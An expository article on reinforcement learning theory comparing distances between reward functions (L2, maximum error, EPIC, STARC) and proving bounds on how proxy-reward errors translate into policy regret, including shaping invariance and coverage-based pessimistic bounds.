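# Which distances between reward functions predict policy regret

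## Policies, regret and equivalent reward functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A reward function defines success by assigning a number to every step the program can take. The rules of a board game supply that number, but for most other tasks nobody can write it down exactly. Even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images usually needs a reward function learned from human data, according to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020).

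Training often uses a proxy reward in place of the true reward, the function that expresses what people want. The two will disagree somewhere, but the disagreement matters only through its effect on the policy, the rule for choosing actions that training produces. Regret is how much true reward the policy loses as a result. Training a policy to measure its regret is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for distances between reward functions, which are numbers computed directly from the two functions that should be small when the regret will be small. Whether a distance predicts regret depends on how regret is defined and on which differences between reward functions are harmless.

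### Returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A triple (s, a, s') is a transition. A policy π gives each action a probability in each state. Running it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … whose return is the discounted sum of rewards

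G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy's return, J(π), is the average of G over the trajectories it produces, and a policy is optimal if it maximises J. Most of the theorems assume that S and A are finite and that every state is reachable.

It helps to separate what a policy does from what its actions are worth. The occupancy measure η of a policy is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to make each transition:

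η(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the transition at time t is (s, a, s')).

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat η and R as two long vectors with one entry per transition. Swapping the sum over time for a sum over transitions then gives

J(π) = η · R = Σ η(s, a, s') R(s, a, s').

All the complications of the environment sit inside η, which does not depend on the reward at all. The reward enters linearly.

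The policy makes exactly one transition at each time step, so the probabilities for step t add up to 1 and contribute γᵗ to the sum of the entries of η. That sum is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) for every policy, which is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99. In a problem with a single state and γ = 0.95, a policy that takes action a 70% of the time and action b 30% of the time has an occupancy of 14 on a and 6 on b. Its return is 14 times the reward for a plus 6 times the reward for b.

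So (1−γ)η is a probability distribution over transitions. If the process stopped with probability 1−γ after each step, this distribution would give the probability of each transition being the last. The return is the average reward under this distribution, multiplied by 1/(1−γ).

Because return is linear in the reward, J(π) − Ĵ(π) = η · (R − R̂), where R̂ is a proxy for R and Ĵ is the return it assigns. Most of the later results rest on this. An error in the proxy's reward for a transition changes the return it assigns to a policy only in proportion to how often the policy makes that transition. Errors on transitions that a policy never makes have no effect on the return the proxy assigns to it, though they may still determine whether training moves towards another policy that does make them.

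### Three kinds of regret

Let π* be an optimal policy for the true reward and π̂* an optimal policy for the proxy. The optimal-policy regret is

J(π*) − J(π̂*).

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on this quantity, which is defined for the case where optimisation succeeds completely. When several policies tie for best under the proxy, its value also depends on which one is chosen.

Worst-case regret drops the supposition that anyone reaches an optimum. Consider any change from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that does not lower the proxy return, and ask how much true return the change can destroy:

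max { J(π₁) − J(π₂) : Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) } / (max J − min J).

The denominator is the range of true returns over all policies. A loss of five units is large when this range is six units but small when it is six thousand, so dividing by the range puts losses on a common scale from 0 to 1. If the range is zero, all policies have the same true return and the regret is zero. The condition allows ties, so a proxy that gives every policy the same return permits a change from the best policy to the worst. Its worst-case regret is therefore 1 unless the true reward also gives every policy the same return.

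Realised regret is J(π*) − J(π_train), where π_train is the policy that a particular training run on the proxy produces. It depends on the learning algorithm, the length of the run and the random seed, as well as the two reward functions.

An example from Gleave and colleagues shows how much optimal-policy regret and worst-case regret can differ. An agent can go to one of three states, A, B or C. From best to worst, the user ranks them A, B, C, and the proxy ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the true returns for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, and the proxy returns are 10, 0 and 9. An optimal policy for either reward goes to A, so the optimal-policy regret is zero. But switching from B to C raises the proxy return from 0 to 9 and lowers the true return from 9 to 0, a loss of 0.9 of the range of true returns. The loss can be slightly larger with random policies. A policy that goes to A with probability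 0.9 and to B otherwise has a proxy return of 9 and a true return of 9.9. Always going to C instead gives the same proxy return but a true return of 0, so the worst-case regret is 0.99.

Optimal-policy regret, divided by the range, never exceeds worst-case regret, because moving from π* to π̂* never lowers the proxy return and is therefore one of the changes over which worst-case regret takes its maximum. The same bound holds for realised regret if training reaches at least the proxy return of π*. If training stops below that level, the bound is not guaranteed. Realised regret can then be large even under a perfect proxy, because the policy was badly trained. It can also be smaller than optimal-policy regret, if training stops before the policy has exploited the proxy's errors.

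### Changes that leave the ordering of policies intact

Two reward functions can look quite different and still rank every policy in the same order. The simplest example is positive scaling, where multiplying R by a constant c > 0 multiplies every return by c and so leaves the order unchanged.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Over the first n steps of a trajectory the added terms are

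[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same power of γ, so the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The set of states is finite, so Φ is bounded and γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes as n grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Averaged over starting states, shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes.

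Practitioners first cared about this because they add extra rewards as hints to speed up learning, and carelessly chosen hints can produce an agent that collects hints instead of finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. The invariance itself is older; the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit it to Porteus in 1975. One might think that shaping is safe because a loop through the states earns nothing extra, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects this. Take γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 in every state. Shaping then adds +1 to every transition, so a loop does pay at each step. It pays every other policy too, and each of them gains exactly 10 in total. (The same arithmetic shows that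 adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping.)

If an episode ends after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes, and a policy could gain by choosing where to stop. The usual fix, which the 2026 paper attributes to later work by Grześ, is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state.

The third harmless change is S'-redistribution, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* introduced. It moves reward across next states but keeps the expected reward of every state and action the same. It also covers arbitrary changes to the reward of transitions that cannot happen. Suppose that an action leads to state s₁ or state s₂ with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state and a reward of 2 for s₁ and 0 for s₂ both average 1, so they are interchangeable because a policy's expected return depends only on the average. Unlike scaling and shaping, S'-redistribution depends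 on the transition function. If the probability of s₁ rises to 0.9, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages 1.8, so they are no longer interchangeable.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for fixed states, actions, transition function and discount factor, two reward functions order policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. The starting distribution does not matter as long as every state is reachable.

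One direction of the proof is already done, since each change multiplies all returns by a positive number, shifts them by a constant or leaves them alone. For the other direction, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, and J is a linear function on it. Two linear functions rank the points of such a solid identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Counting dimensions then shows that only shaping and S'-redistribution can leave J unchanged up to a constant. A reward function is a list of |S|²|A| numbers, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. S'-redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S|−1) dimensions and shaping for another |S|. This leaves |S|(|A|−1), which is the dimension of the polytope.

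The experiments in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) use small random environments with 32 states and four actions, where a reward function has 4,096 entries. S'-redistribution accounts for 3,968 dimensions and shaping for 32. That leaves 96 that can affect how policies compare, and one of those is only scale. A distance that treats all 4,096 entries alike therefore mostly measures differences that cannot matter in that environment.

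A weaker requirement is that only the optimal policies agree. The A, C, B proxy meets it but still ranks B and C in the wrong order. Another option is to require that the optimal policies agree in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. This rules out S'-redistribution, and Gleave and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by scaling and shaping. The justification is a converse result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which shows that any other change may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

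Two rewards that are equivalent in any of these senses may not train equally well, because equivalence concerns only finished policies. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values, the running estimates of the return from each state and action, are shifted by the potential. Shaping can therefore greatly reduce the exploration a learner needs, or increase it, so two proxies with identical optimal-policy regret and identical worst-case regret may have quite different realised regret after a run of limited length.

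### Pseudometrics and the failure of L2 distance

A metric is a function d that is never negative, is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), and is zero only when its two arguments are the same object. The last requirement is wrong for reward functions. A reward and a shaped copy of it are different functions, so any metric must assign them a positive distance, even though replacing one with the other causes neither optimal-policy nor worst-case regret. A pseudometric keeps the other requirements but can be zero between different objects. A suitable distance between rewards is a pseudometric that is zero exactly when the rewards are equivalent.

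The triangle inequality is also useful in practice. Gleave and colleagues consider a benchmark whose true reward takes substantial resources to query. Its designers can build a stand-in once, within ε of the true reward, and compare every new candidate with the stand-in. A candidate's distance to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus ε.

The most obvious distance to try is the L2 distance, which treats the two rewards as vectors and takes the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

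‖R − R̂‖ = √( Σ (R(s, a, s') − R̂(s, a, s'))² ).

It goes wrong in both directions. R and 10R order all policies identically, yet they lie 9‖R‖ apart, and this can be as large as one likes. Meanwhile εR and −εR lie only 2ε‖R‖ apart, which shrinks to nothing as ε does. They order all policies in opposite ways. A proxy of −εR for a true reward of εR has a worst-case regret of 1, the maximum, because its best policy is the worst one available. (The exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return.)

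The loss in that last case is small in absolute terms, because every return under εR is small. A distance like L2 controls the raw loss, which may be enough when the reward is in meaningful units, such as money. But reward functions learned from comparisons or demonstrations seldom have such units.

Rescaling both rewards to length one before comparing them removes the effect of scale but not of shaping. Suppose we add the same shaping term to R and −R, at right angles to R and ten times as long. The two sums still order policies in opposite ways. But after rescaling they are only about 0.2 apart, while exact opposites would be 2 apart, because the shared term makes up most of each sum even though it affects no decision. EPIC, a distance that ignores shaping, scale and dynamics, and STARC, a distance built on the ordering of policies in one environment, therefore both begin with canonicalisation,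 which replaces each reward with a standard representative of all those equivalent to it.

Experiments by Skalse and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters outside constructed examples. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments and correlated more than 200 candidate distances with optimal-policy regret, which they divided by the range of returns and averaged over both choices of which reward counts as true. Plain L2 distance had a correlation of 0.304. Rescaling the rewards to unit length first raised it to 0.618, and the best candidate, which removed shaping as well as scale, reached 0.876. The order of these results is more informative than their size, because the experimenters multiplied 70% of the rewards by a random factor of up to ten and applied random shaping to half, and L2 distance handles both changes badly. It would presumably do better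 on proxies that already shared a scale and carried little shaping.

### Scoring a trained policy

Most work on reward learning has not used a distance between reward functions. Researchers usually test a proxy by training a policy on it and observing what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. On a benchmark, where the true reward is available, the experimenter can compute the policy's true return. Elsewhere, someone has to inspect its behaviour.

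This test measures the realised regret of one run, with one algorithm, in one environment. If that is the run one intends to deploy, the test is hard to improve on except by using less compute. Using the score to judge the reward function itself is more problematic. Skalse and colleagues add that a purely empirical test does not help to prove anything about a reward learning method in advance. Checking the proxy against held-out data takes less compute, but optimisation shifts behaviour towards transitions that the data may not contain.

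A false negative occurs when the proxy is fine but training fails. Reinforcement learning is unreliable, so a poor score may reflect bad settings or too short a run. The experimenter then discards a reward function that a better optimiser could have used to find a good policy.

False positives are more worrying because nothing looks wrong. The proxy that ranks A, C, B passes the test with a perfect score as long as A is reachable, so watching the agent go to A does not reveal the error in the reward function. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the user will want B, but the best policy under the proxy will go to C, the worst of the three.

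Even a change in the environment much subtler than the loss of a state can give two reward functions different optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a three-by-three grid, called Path and Cliff. When every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, and either would pass as a substitute for the other under the rollout method. When the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, the optimal policy for Cliff changes. The agent then walks along the top row, where it receives a penalty of 1, to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4.

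They also found the problem in rewards that were not designed to show it. In their PointMaze task, an agent steers around a wall to a goal, and policies trained on the true reward averaged a return of −5.19. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. The policies trained alongside these rewards averaged −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. Their explanation is that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that the original policies made but wrong on others that a new policy makes while it is still learning.

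An optimiser that failed on a good reward could also produce a return of −27.3, and we can't tell from the score alone which happened. The experimenters had other evidence, because they also computed distances directly from the reward functions, without any training. By these distances, both rewards were roughly ten times as far from the true reward as two other learned rewards, on which training from scratch had given returns of −5.47 and −5.57.

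## Bounding regret by the largest reward error

The simplest guarantee about regret uses the largest error that the proxy makes on any single transition:

ε = max |R(s, a, s') − R̂(s, a, s')|.

The largest reward error, ε, is the uniform (L∞) distance between the two rewards. A policy that is optimal for the proxy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in true return, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee holds for every transition function and starting distribution, and it doesn't require knowing which policies training will produce.

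To prove it, start with a single policy π. Its true and proxy returns differ by η · (R − R̂). No entry of R − R̂ is larger than ε in size, and the entries of η add up to 1/(1−γ), so

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε/(1−γ).

Now split the optimal-policy regret into three terms by adding and subtracting the proxy returns of both policies:

J(π*) − J(π̂*) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂*)] + [Ĵ(π̂*) − J(π̂*)].

The first and last terms are each the difference between one policy's returns under the two reward functions, so neither exceeds ε/(1−γ). The middle term is at most zero because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂*. The sum is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ).

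With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.4 at γ = 0.95 and 2 at γ = 0.99. The highest possible return grows by the same factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is 2% of it in both cases.

The proof uses the optimality of π̂* only to show that the middle term is zero or negative. The same is true for any change from π₁ to π₂ that does not lower the proxy return, and Skalse and colleagues prove the bound in this more general form. Dividing this general bound by the range of true returns therefore gives a bound on worst-case regret. If training stops δ short of the best proxy return, the middle term is at most δ, so the realised regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ) + δ.

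The constant 2 in the bound cannot be reduced. Suppose the agent chooses once, at the start, between two absorbing states, which it can never leave. One gives a true reward of +ε per step and the other −ε, including the step that enters it. The proxy gives 0 to both, so its largest error is ε. The true returns are ε/(1−γ) and −ε/(1−γ), so an optimiser that breaks the tie the wrong way loses exactly 2ε/(1−γ). Even without a tie, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound, because a tiny proxy bonus for the worse state is enough to make choosing it uniquely optimal under the proxy.

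In this example, the error is as large as possible at every step and has opposite signs for the two policies. Errors of mixed sign partly cancel along a trajectory, so an ordinary proxy will usually lead to regret below the bound.

### Older versions of the bound

Results of this kind come from work on approximate planning. Some programs approximate the value of each state, meaning the return from that state onwards, because a full table would be too large. Singh and Yee (1994) asked in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* whether small errors in these values could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. They studied the greedy policy, which picks the action with the best immediate reward plus discounted approximate value. If every approximate value is within v of the optimal one, this policy's return is at most 2γv/(1−γ) below optimal, which tightens a 1987 result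 of Bertsekas by a factor of γ.

Singh and Yee also allow for errors of up to ε in the rewards, and the bound becomes (2γv + 2ε)/(1−γ). This bound is weak when applied directly to a proxy reward. Optimal values under the proxy can be off by ε/(1−γ), and substituting that for v gives 2ε/(1−γ)², which is 8 instead of 0.4 in the first numerical case above. The result is weaker because their bound covers value errors of any pattern, so the greedy policy may make a new mistake at every step, whereas a policy that is optimal for a proxy reward is optimal for one consistent problem.

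The other ancestor is the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their agent explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it. The lemma shows that if all the model's expected rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to the real ones, every policy has nearly the same return in both. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern form for rewards between 0 and 1. The two returns of a policy differ by at most

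ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²),

where ε_R is the largest reward error and ε_T is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. With correct transitions the second term vanishes, which leaves the first step of the proof above. Lobel and Parr then use the same three-term split to get from returns to regret.

They replace the second term with a tight bound of their own. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the rewards alone can change a return by at most 1. By their formula, an error of 0.01 in the transitions alone can change it by about 33. Transition errors have a larger effect because they change which states the policy visits, and these changes accumulate over time, whereas reward errors leave the occupancy measure unchanged.

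### Large errors without regret, and small errors with total regret

Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95, and the proxy adds 5 to the reward of every transition. Adding a constant is a form of shaping, so the regret is zero. But ε is 5 and the bound is 200, ten times the largest possible difference in true return between two policies. Multiplying the reward by a large positive constant, or changing it on a transition that cannot happen, can also raise the bound without causing any regret.

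The opposite failure, in which the bound is small but the regret is large, is more dangerous. In the example with two absorbing states, a loss of 2ε/(1−γ) is the entire range of true returns, so the worst-case regret is 1 however small ε is. Singh and Yee warned that a small loss of return need not mean the agent nearly succeeded, and gave the example of a task whose only objective is to reach a goal. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which discounting by 50 steps reduces to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, at the start. Suppose also that the proxy matches the true reward except that it adds 0.001 for each step the agent stands still at the start. Standing still forever has a proxy return of 0.01, so the optimal policy for the proxy never leaves the start. The bound is 0.02 and the actual loss is only about 0.005, but that loss is all the return the agent could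 have earned.

The uniform bound guarantees a low worst-case regret only if ε is small compared with (1−γ)(max J − min J), the range of true returns per step. In the goal example, that range is about 0.0005, and the proxy's error is twice as large.

Experiments by Skalse and colleagues in small random environments suggest how much the two failures matter. The raw maximum error had a correlation of 0.333 with regret relative to the range, little better than the 0.304 for plain L2 distance. Dividing each reward by its largest entry first raised the maximum error's correlation to 0.555, while removing shaping and S'-redistribution without any rescaling lowered it to 0.140. When they removed shaping and S'-redistribution and then rescaled the rewards to unit L2 length, the maximum error reached 0.858 and L2 distance reached 0.856. Most of the improvement over the raw error therefore comes from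 how the rewards are prepared, though the maximum error did noticeably worse than L2 distance (0.749 against 0.870) when the rescaling divided by the sum of absolute values instead.

### Minimising over equivalent rewards

One possible repair is to compare the true reward with every scaled and shaped copy of the proxy and keep the smallest error:

ε* = min over c ≥ 0 and Φ of max |R(s, a, s') − cR̂(s, a, s') − γΦ(s') + Φ(s)|.

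Each copy with c > 0 orders policies exactly as the proxy does, so the proof still works with ε* in place of ε (c = 0 is a limiting case). Adding a constant to the proxy or multiplying it by ten no longer changes the bound.

The repair nearly halves the bound for the proxy that ranks A, C, B. Let A, B and C be three actions in a problem with one state and γ = 0.9. Their true rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0.9, which gives the same returns as before. The raw error is 0.9, so the bound is 18, although the range of true returns is only 10. The copy of the proxy with the smallest error multiplies it by 0.1 and adds 0.405, which leaves an error of 0.495 on all three actions. The bound drops to 9.9, or 0.99 of the range, which equals the worst-case regret found earlier. By linear-programming duality, the repaired bound equals the worst-case regret in every problem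 with a single state and finitely many actions. The optimal-policy regret is still zero here, so even the repaired error can be a poor guide to optimal-policy regret.

With more states, the bound can become loose again, because it includes an error of ε* at every step even if no policy can make the transition with that error more than once.

Finding ε* in a finite environment is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently. With 32 states and four actions, it has 34 unknowns and 8,192 inequalities. Skalse and colleagues tried the related task of finding the shaped copy of a reward with the smallest maximum, but their optimiser did not converge, so they left those candidates out. The problem was presumably with the optimiser, since this task is also a linear programme.

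The repair does not solve the problem of small true rewards. Taking c close to 0 shows that ε* never exceeds the largest entry of R, so a tiny true reward gives a tiny ε* even for a proxy that reverses it. Rescaling the true reward as well does not help because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, both rewards can then shrink towards zero, which makes the distance between any two rewards zero. Their baseline NPEC, which uses an average error, instead divides by the distance between the true reward and a reward of zero. But this divisor can also differ greatly from the range of returns. For example, a true reward of 100 on an impossible transition may increase the largest error that a zero reward makes without affecting any policy's return.

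### Why samples cannot certify a maximum

Large environments have too many transitions to check them all, so the usual substitute is to sample some and take the largest error among them. Skalse and colleagues estimate a maximum this way in continuous environments. The estimate can be too low but never too high. If each draw has a 0.001 chance of producing a particular transition, 1,000 independent draws miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Three thousand draws reduce this to 5%, but a transition with a probability of one in a million would need three million draws to reach the same 5%.

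From the 1,000 draws, we can conclude with 95% confidence that transitions with errors above the largest observed error have a combined probability of at most 0.3% under the sampling distribution. But the proof needs a limit on the error of every transition, and an optimised policy may repeat one rare transition at every step. If the proxy's reward for standing still in some state is 1 too high, then at γ = 0.95 the proxy can overstate by 20 the return of a policy that stays there.

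Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this kind of flaw, called Mirage, for their PointMaze task. Mirage matches the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Measured on transitions from random actions, Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than any of the four learned rewards in the experiment. Policies trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

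However the samples are chosen, they cannot certify a bound on the largest reward error if they leave out even one transition. If the true reward on an unchecked transition changed by 1,000, every observation would stay the same, so any method would give the same answer before and after the change. A certificate that the largest error is below 1 would therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

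### Assumptions that make a uniform guarantee possible

A guarantee must therefore assume something about the unchecked transitions, unless the environment is finite and small enough to check every one. For the environment with 32 states and four actions, that takes 4,096 queries, or about 36,000 draws on average if transitions are sampled uniformly at random. When rewards are noisy, each state needs repeated visits, and Kearns and Singh show that the number needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

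They also avoid having to cover every state. Their model merges all the states that the agent has not visited often enough into one absorbing state with zero reward. Because true rewards are non-negative in their setting, this merging can only make the model underestimate a policy's return, apart from estimation error on the remaining states.

Smoothness can replace complete coverage in continuous environments. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every transition lies within r of a sample, then the largest error is at most the largest observed error plus Lr. But this can require a very large number of samples. In the simulated robot arm that Skalse and colleagues use, the state has 11 dimensions, the action has two, and together they determine the next state. If each of these 13 quantities runs from 0 to 1, a grid that comes within 0.1 of every value in each dimension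 needs 5¹³ points, about 1.2 billion.

Bounding the largest reward error takes far fewer samples if both rewards are weighted sums of the same k known features. Their difference is then also a weighted sum of those features, and k noiseless samples with linearly independent features determine all its weights. These weights give the error on every transition, including those far from any sample. The guarantee no longer holds if the true reward depends on a feature missing from the set.

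Many learned rewards are neural networks, but assuming that the true reward is also a network of modest size does little to reduce the number of samples needed. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. It proves that the number of samples needed to learn every such network to within a given largest error grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the number of layers, even if the algorithm chooses each sample based on the earlier ones. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, getting the largest error down to 1/1024 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe.

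The theorem is about learning a network, but it also limits checking one. If a test could use a fixed set of samples to pass every accurate network and reject all others, running it on candidate networks until one passed would be a learning algorithm. The theorem's limit therefore applies to the test too. The limit is for the hardest network of each architecture, so a particular reward may be much easier to learn or check.

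A network's maximum error can be much larger than its average error, even when it learns a function of one variable. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of such a function, and its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times its average error of 0.0028. Guaranteeing a small average error also takes far fewer samples than guaranteeing a small maximum error, because the number needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

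## Bounding regret by error where policies go

The uniform bound charges the proxy for its largest error at every step, even if no relevant policy ever makes the transition with that error. A small change to the proof removes this waste. Let π̂ be the policy that training produces, and let η* and η̂ be the occupancy measures of π* and π̂. If we keep the errors as sums over transitions instead of replacing each one with ε, the three-term split of regret becomes

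J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σ η*(R − R̂) + Σ η̂(R̂ − R) − [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*)].

This is an identity, and it holds for any π̂. The bracket is the margin by which π̂ beats π* on the proxy. It is at least zero whenever π̂ does as well as π* on the proxy, and dropping it then gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ η*(R − R̂) + Σ η̂(R̂ − R).

### Why the sign of an error matters

The first sum is positive when the proxy undervalues the best policy, and the second is positive when the proxy overvalues the policy that training produced. Errors in the opposite directions lower the bound.

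In the earlier goal task, γ is 0.9 and the proxy adds 0.001 for each step the agent stands still at the start. The first sum is zero because the best policy never stands still, and the second is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 because the learned policy always does. If the proxy instead subtracts 0.001 for each of these steps, its largest error and the uniform bound of 0.02 stay the same. But the agent now walks to the goal, so both sums are zero and there is no regret.

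The two sums combine into Σ (η* − η̂)(R − R̂), so an error on a transition affects the bound only if one policy makes that transition more often than the other. If the proxy adds 5 to every reward at γ = 0.95, the first sum is −100 and the second is +100, so the bound is zero, whereas the uniform bound was 200. Potential shaping and S'-redistribution cancel in the same way. A change of scale can still inflate the bound, because the bracket we dropped grows with the proxy.

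The bound also matches optimal-policy regret in the example where the proxy ranks A, C, B. Both policies go to A, where the proxy has no error, so the bound is zero. Worst-case regret also covers changes between other policies, such as from B to C, so a bound on it has to control the errors along every policy.

### From occupancies to data

Someone who checks a proxy before training knows neither occupancy measure. What they usually have is a set of transitions from some other source, such as demonstrations or an earlier policy. Let D be the distribution of these transitions, the coverage distribution. Let d = (1−γ)η be the distribution of transitions under a policy π, and let w = d/D be the ratio between the two. Then

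|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σ D · w · |R − R̂|.

There are two common ways to separate the ratio from the error. One takes out the largest ratio, C_max, and leaves the average error:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ C_max/(1−γ) × (average of |R − R̂| under D).

The other applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which leaves the root-mean-square error:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ √(1+χ²)/(1−γ) × (root-mean-square of R − R̂ under D).

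Here χ² = Σ D(w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's transitions from the data. It is zero if the policy makes each transition as often as it occurs in the data, and infinite if the policy makes a transition that never occurs in the data. Both C_max and 1+χ² are coverage coefficients. 1+χ² is the average of w over the policy's own transitions, so it never exceeds C_max.

Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except on one self-loop, a transition from a state back to itself, where its reward is 1 too high. The self-loop makes up 0.001 of the data, so the average error is only 0.001. But at γ = 0.95, for a policy that stays there forever, the proxy overstates the return by 20, and both bounds equal this value exactly. The largest ratio is 1,000, so the first bound is 1,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 20. In the second bound, √(1+χ²) is about 31.6 and the root-mean-square error is about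 0.0316, which gives 31.6 × 20 × 0.0316 ≈ 20.

The two bounds differ when a policy overuses a rare transition but the error is not concentrated there. Suppose the proxy is 0.1 too high on every transition, and the policy spends 1% of its steps on the self-loop and otherwise follows the data. The proxy then overstates the policy's return by 2. The largest ratio is 10, so the first bound is 20, while the second is about 2.1.

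### Covering every policy or one good policy

The regret bound requires the data to cover both π* and π̂. The policy π* is fixed, but π̂ depends on the proxy's errors, because maximising the proxy favours policies that it overvalues. A guarantee for ordinary (greedy) maximisation must therefore assume that the data cover every policy that the errors might make optimal under the proxy.

Pessimistic optimisation avoids this requirement. Let b(π) be a limit on how far the proxy can misjudge the return of π, and choose π̂ to maximise Ĵ(π) − b(π) instead of Ĵ(π). Then

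J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − b(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2b(π*).

The first and last steps use the definition of b, and the middle step holds because π̂ maximises the penalised objective. The regret is at most 2b(π*), which does not depend on how well the data cover the learned policy. The argument does not require π* to be optimal, so if the data cover some good policy well, π̂ will be nearly as good as that policy or better.

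*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bounds regret this way for single-step problems, such as choosing a response to a prompt. The data come from a reference policy. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, the coverage coefficient 1+χ² is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the reference policy's probability of giving that response. If the learned reward has root-mean-square error e, the regret is at most 2e√(C_all − 1) for greedy maximisation and 2e√(C_best − 1) for pessimistic maximisation. C_best is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. C_all is calculated the same way, but uses for each prompt the rarest response that any candidate reward function could rank first. The argument for the pessimistic bound follows earlier work by Rashidinejad and colleagues on learning from fixed datasets.

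The two bounds can differ widely. Suppose there is one prompt, to which the reference policy gives the best response half of the time and each of 1,000 other responses with probability 0.0005. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and e is 0.01. C_best is 2, so the pessimistic bound is 0.02. C_all is 2,000, so the greedy bound is about 0.89, nearly the whole range of rewards. That is about twice the largest regret possible here, but the proxy can still overvalue a rare response by about 0.45 if the entire error falls on it. The pessimistic objective subtracts about 0.45 from the score of each rare response and only 0.01 from that of the common one.

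If the best response is itself one of the rare ones, C_best is also 2,000, and the pessimistic policy's caution may lead it to choose the common response instead. Lee and colleagues also point out that the method needs the reference policy's probabilities and a limit on e in advance. If the candidate reward functions do not include the true one, part of e comes from that mismatch, and a safe limit on e may be too loose to be useful.

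### Errors that are the same for every response

In these bounds, e is the prediction error after Lee and colleagues centre each reward function by subtracting, for each prompt, its average over the reference policy's responses. For example, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) might score every response to one prompt 3 too high and every response to another 3 too low. Its ordinary error is 3, but its centred error is zero. The regret is also zero, because the policy chooses among responses to the same prompt. Adding a number that depends only on the prompt is potential shaping in a one-step problem, so centring is a simple form of canonicalisation.

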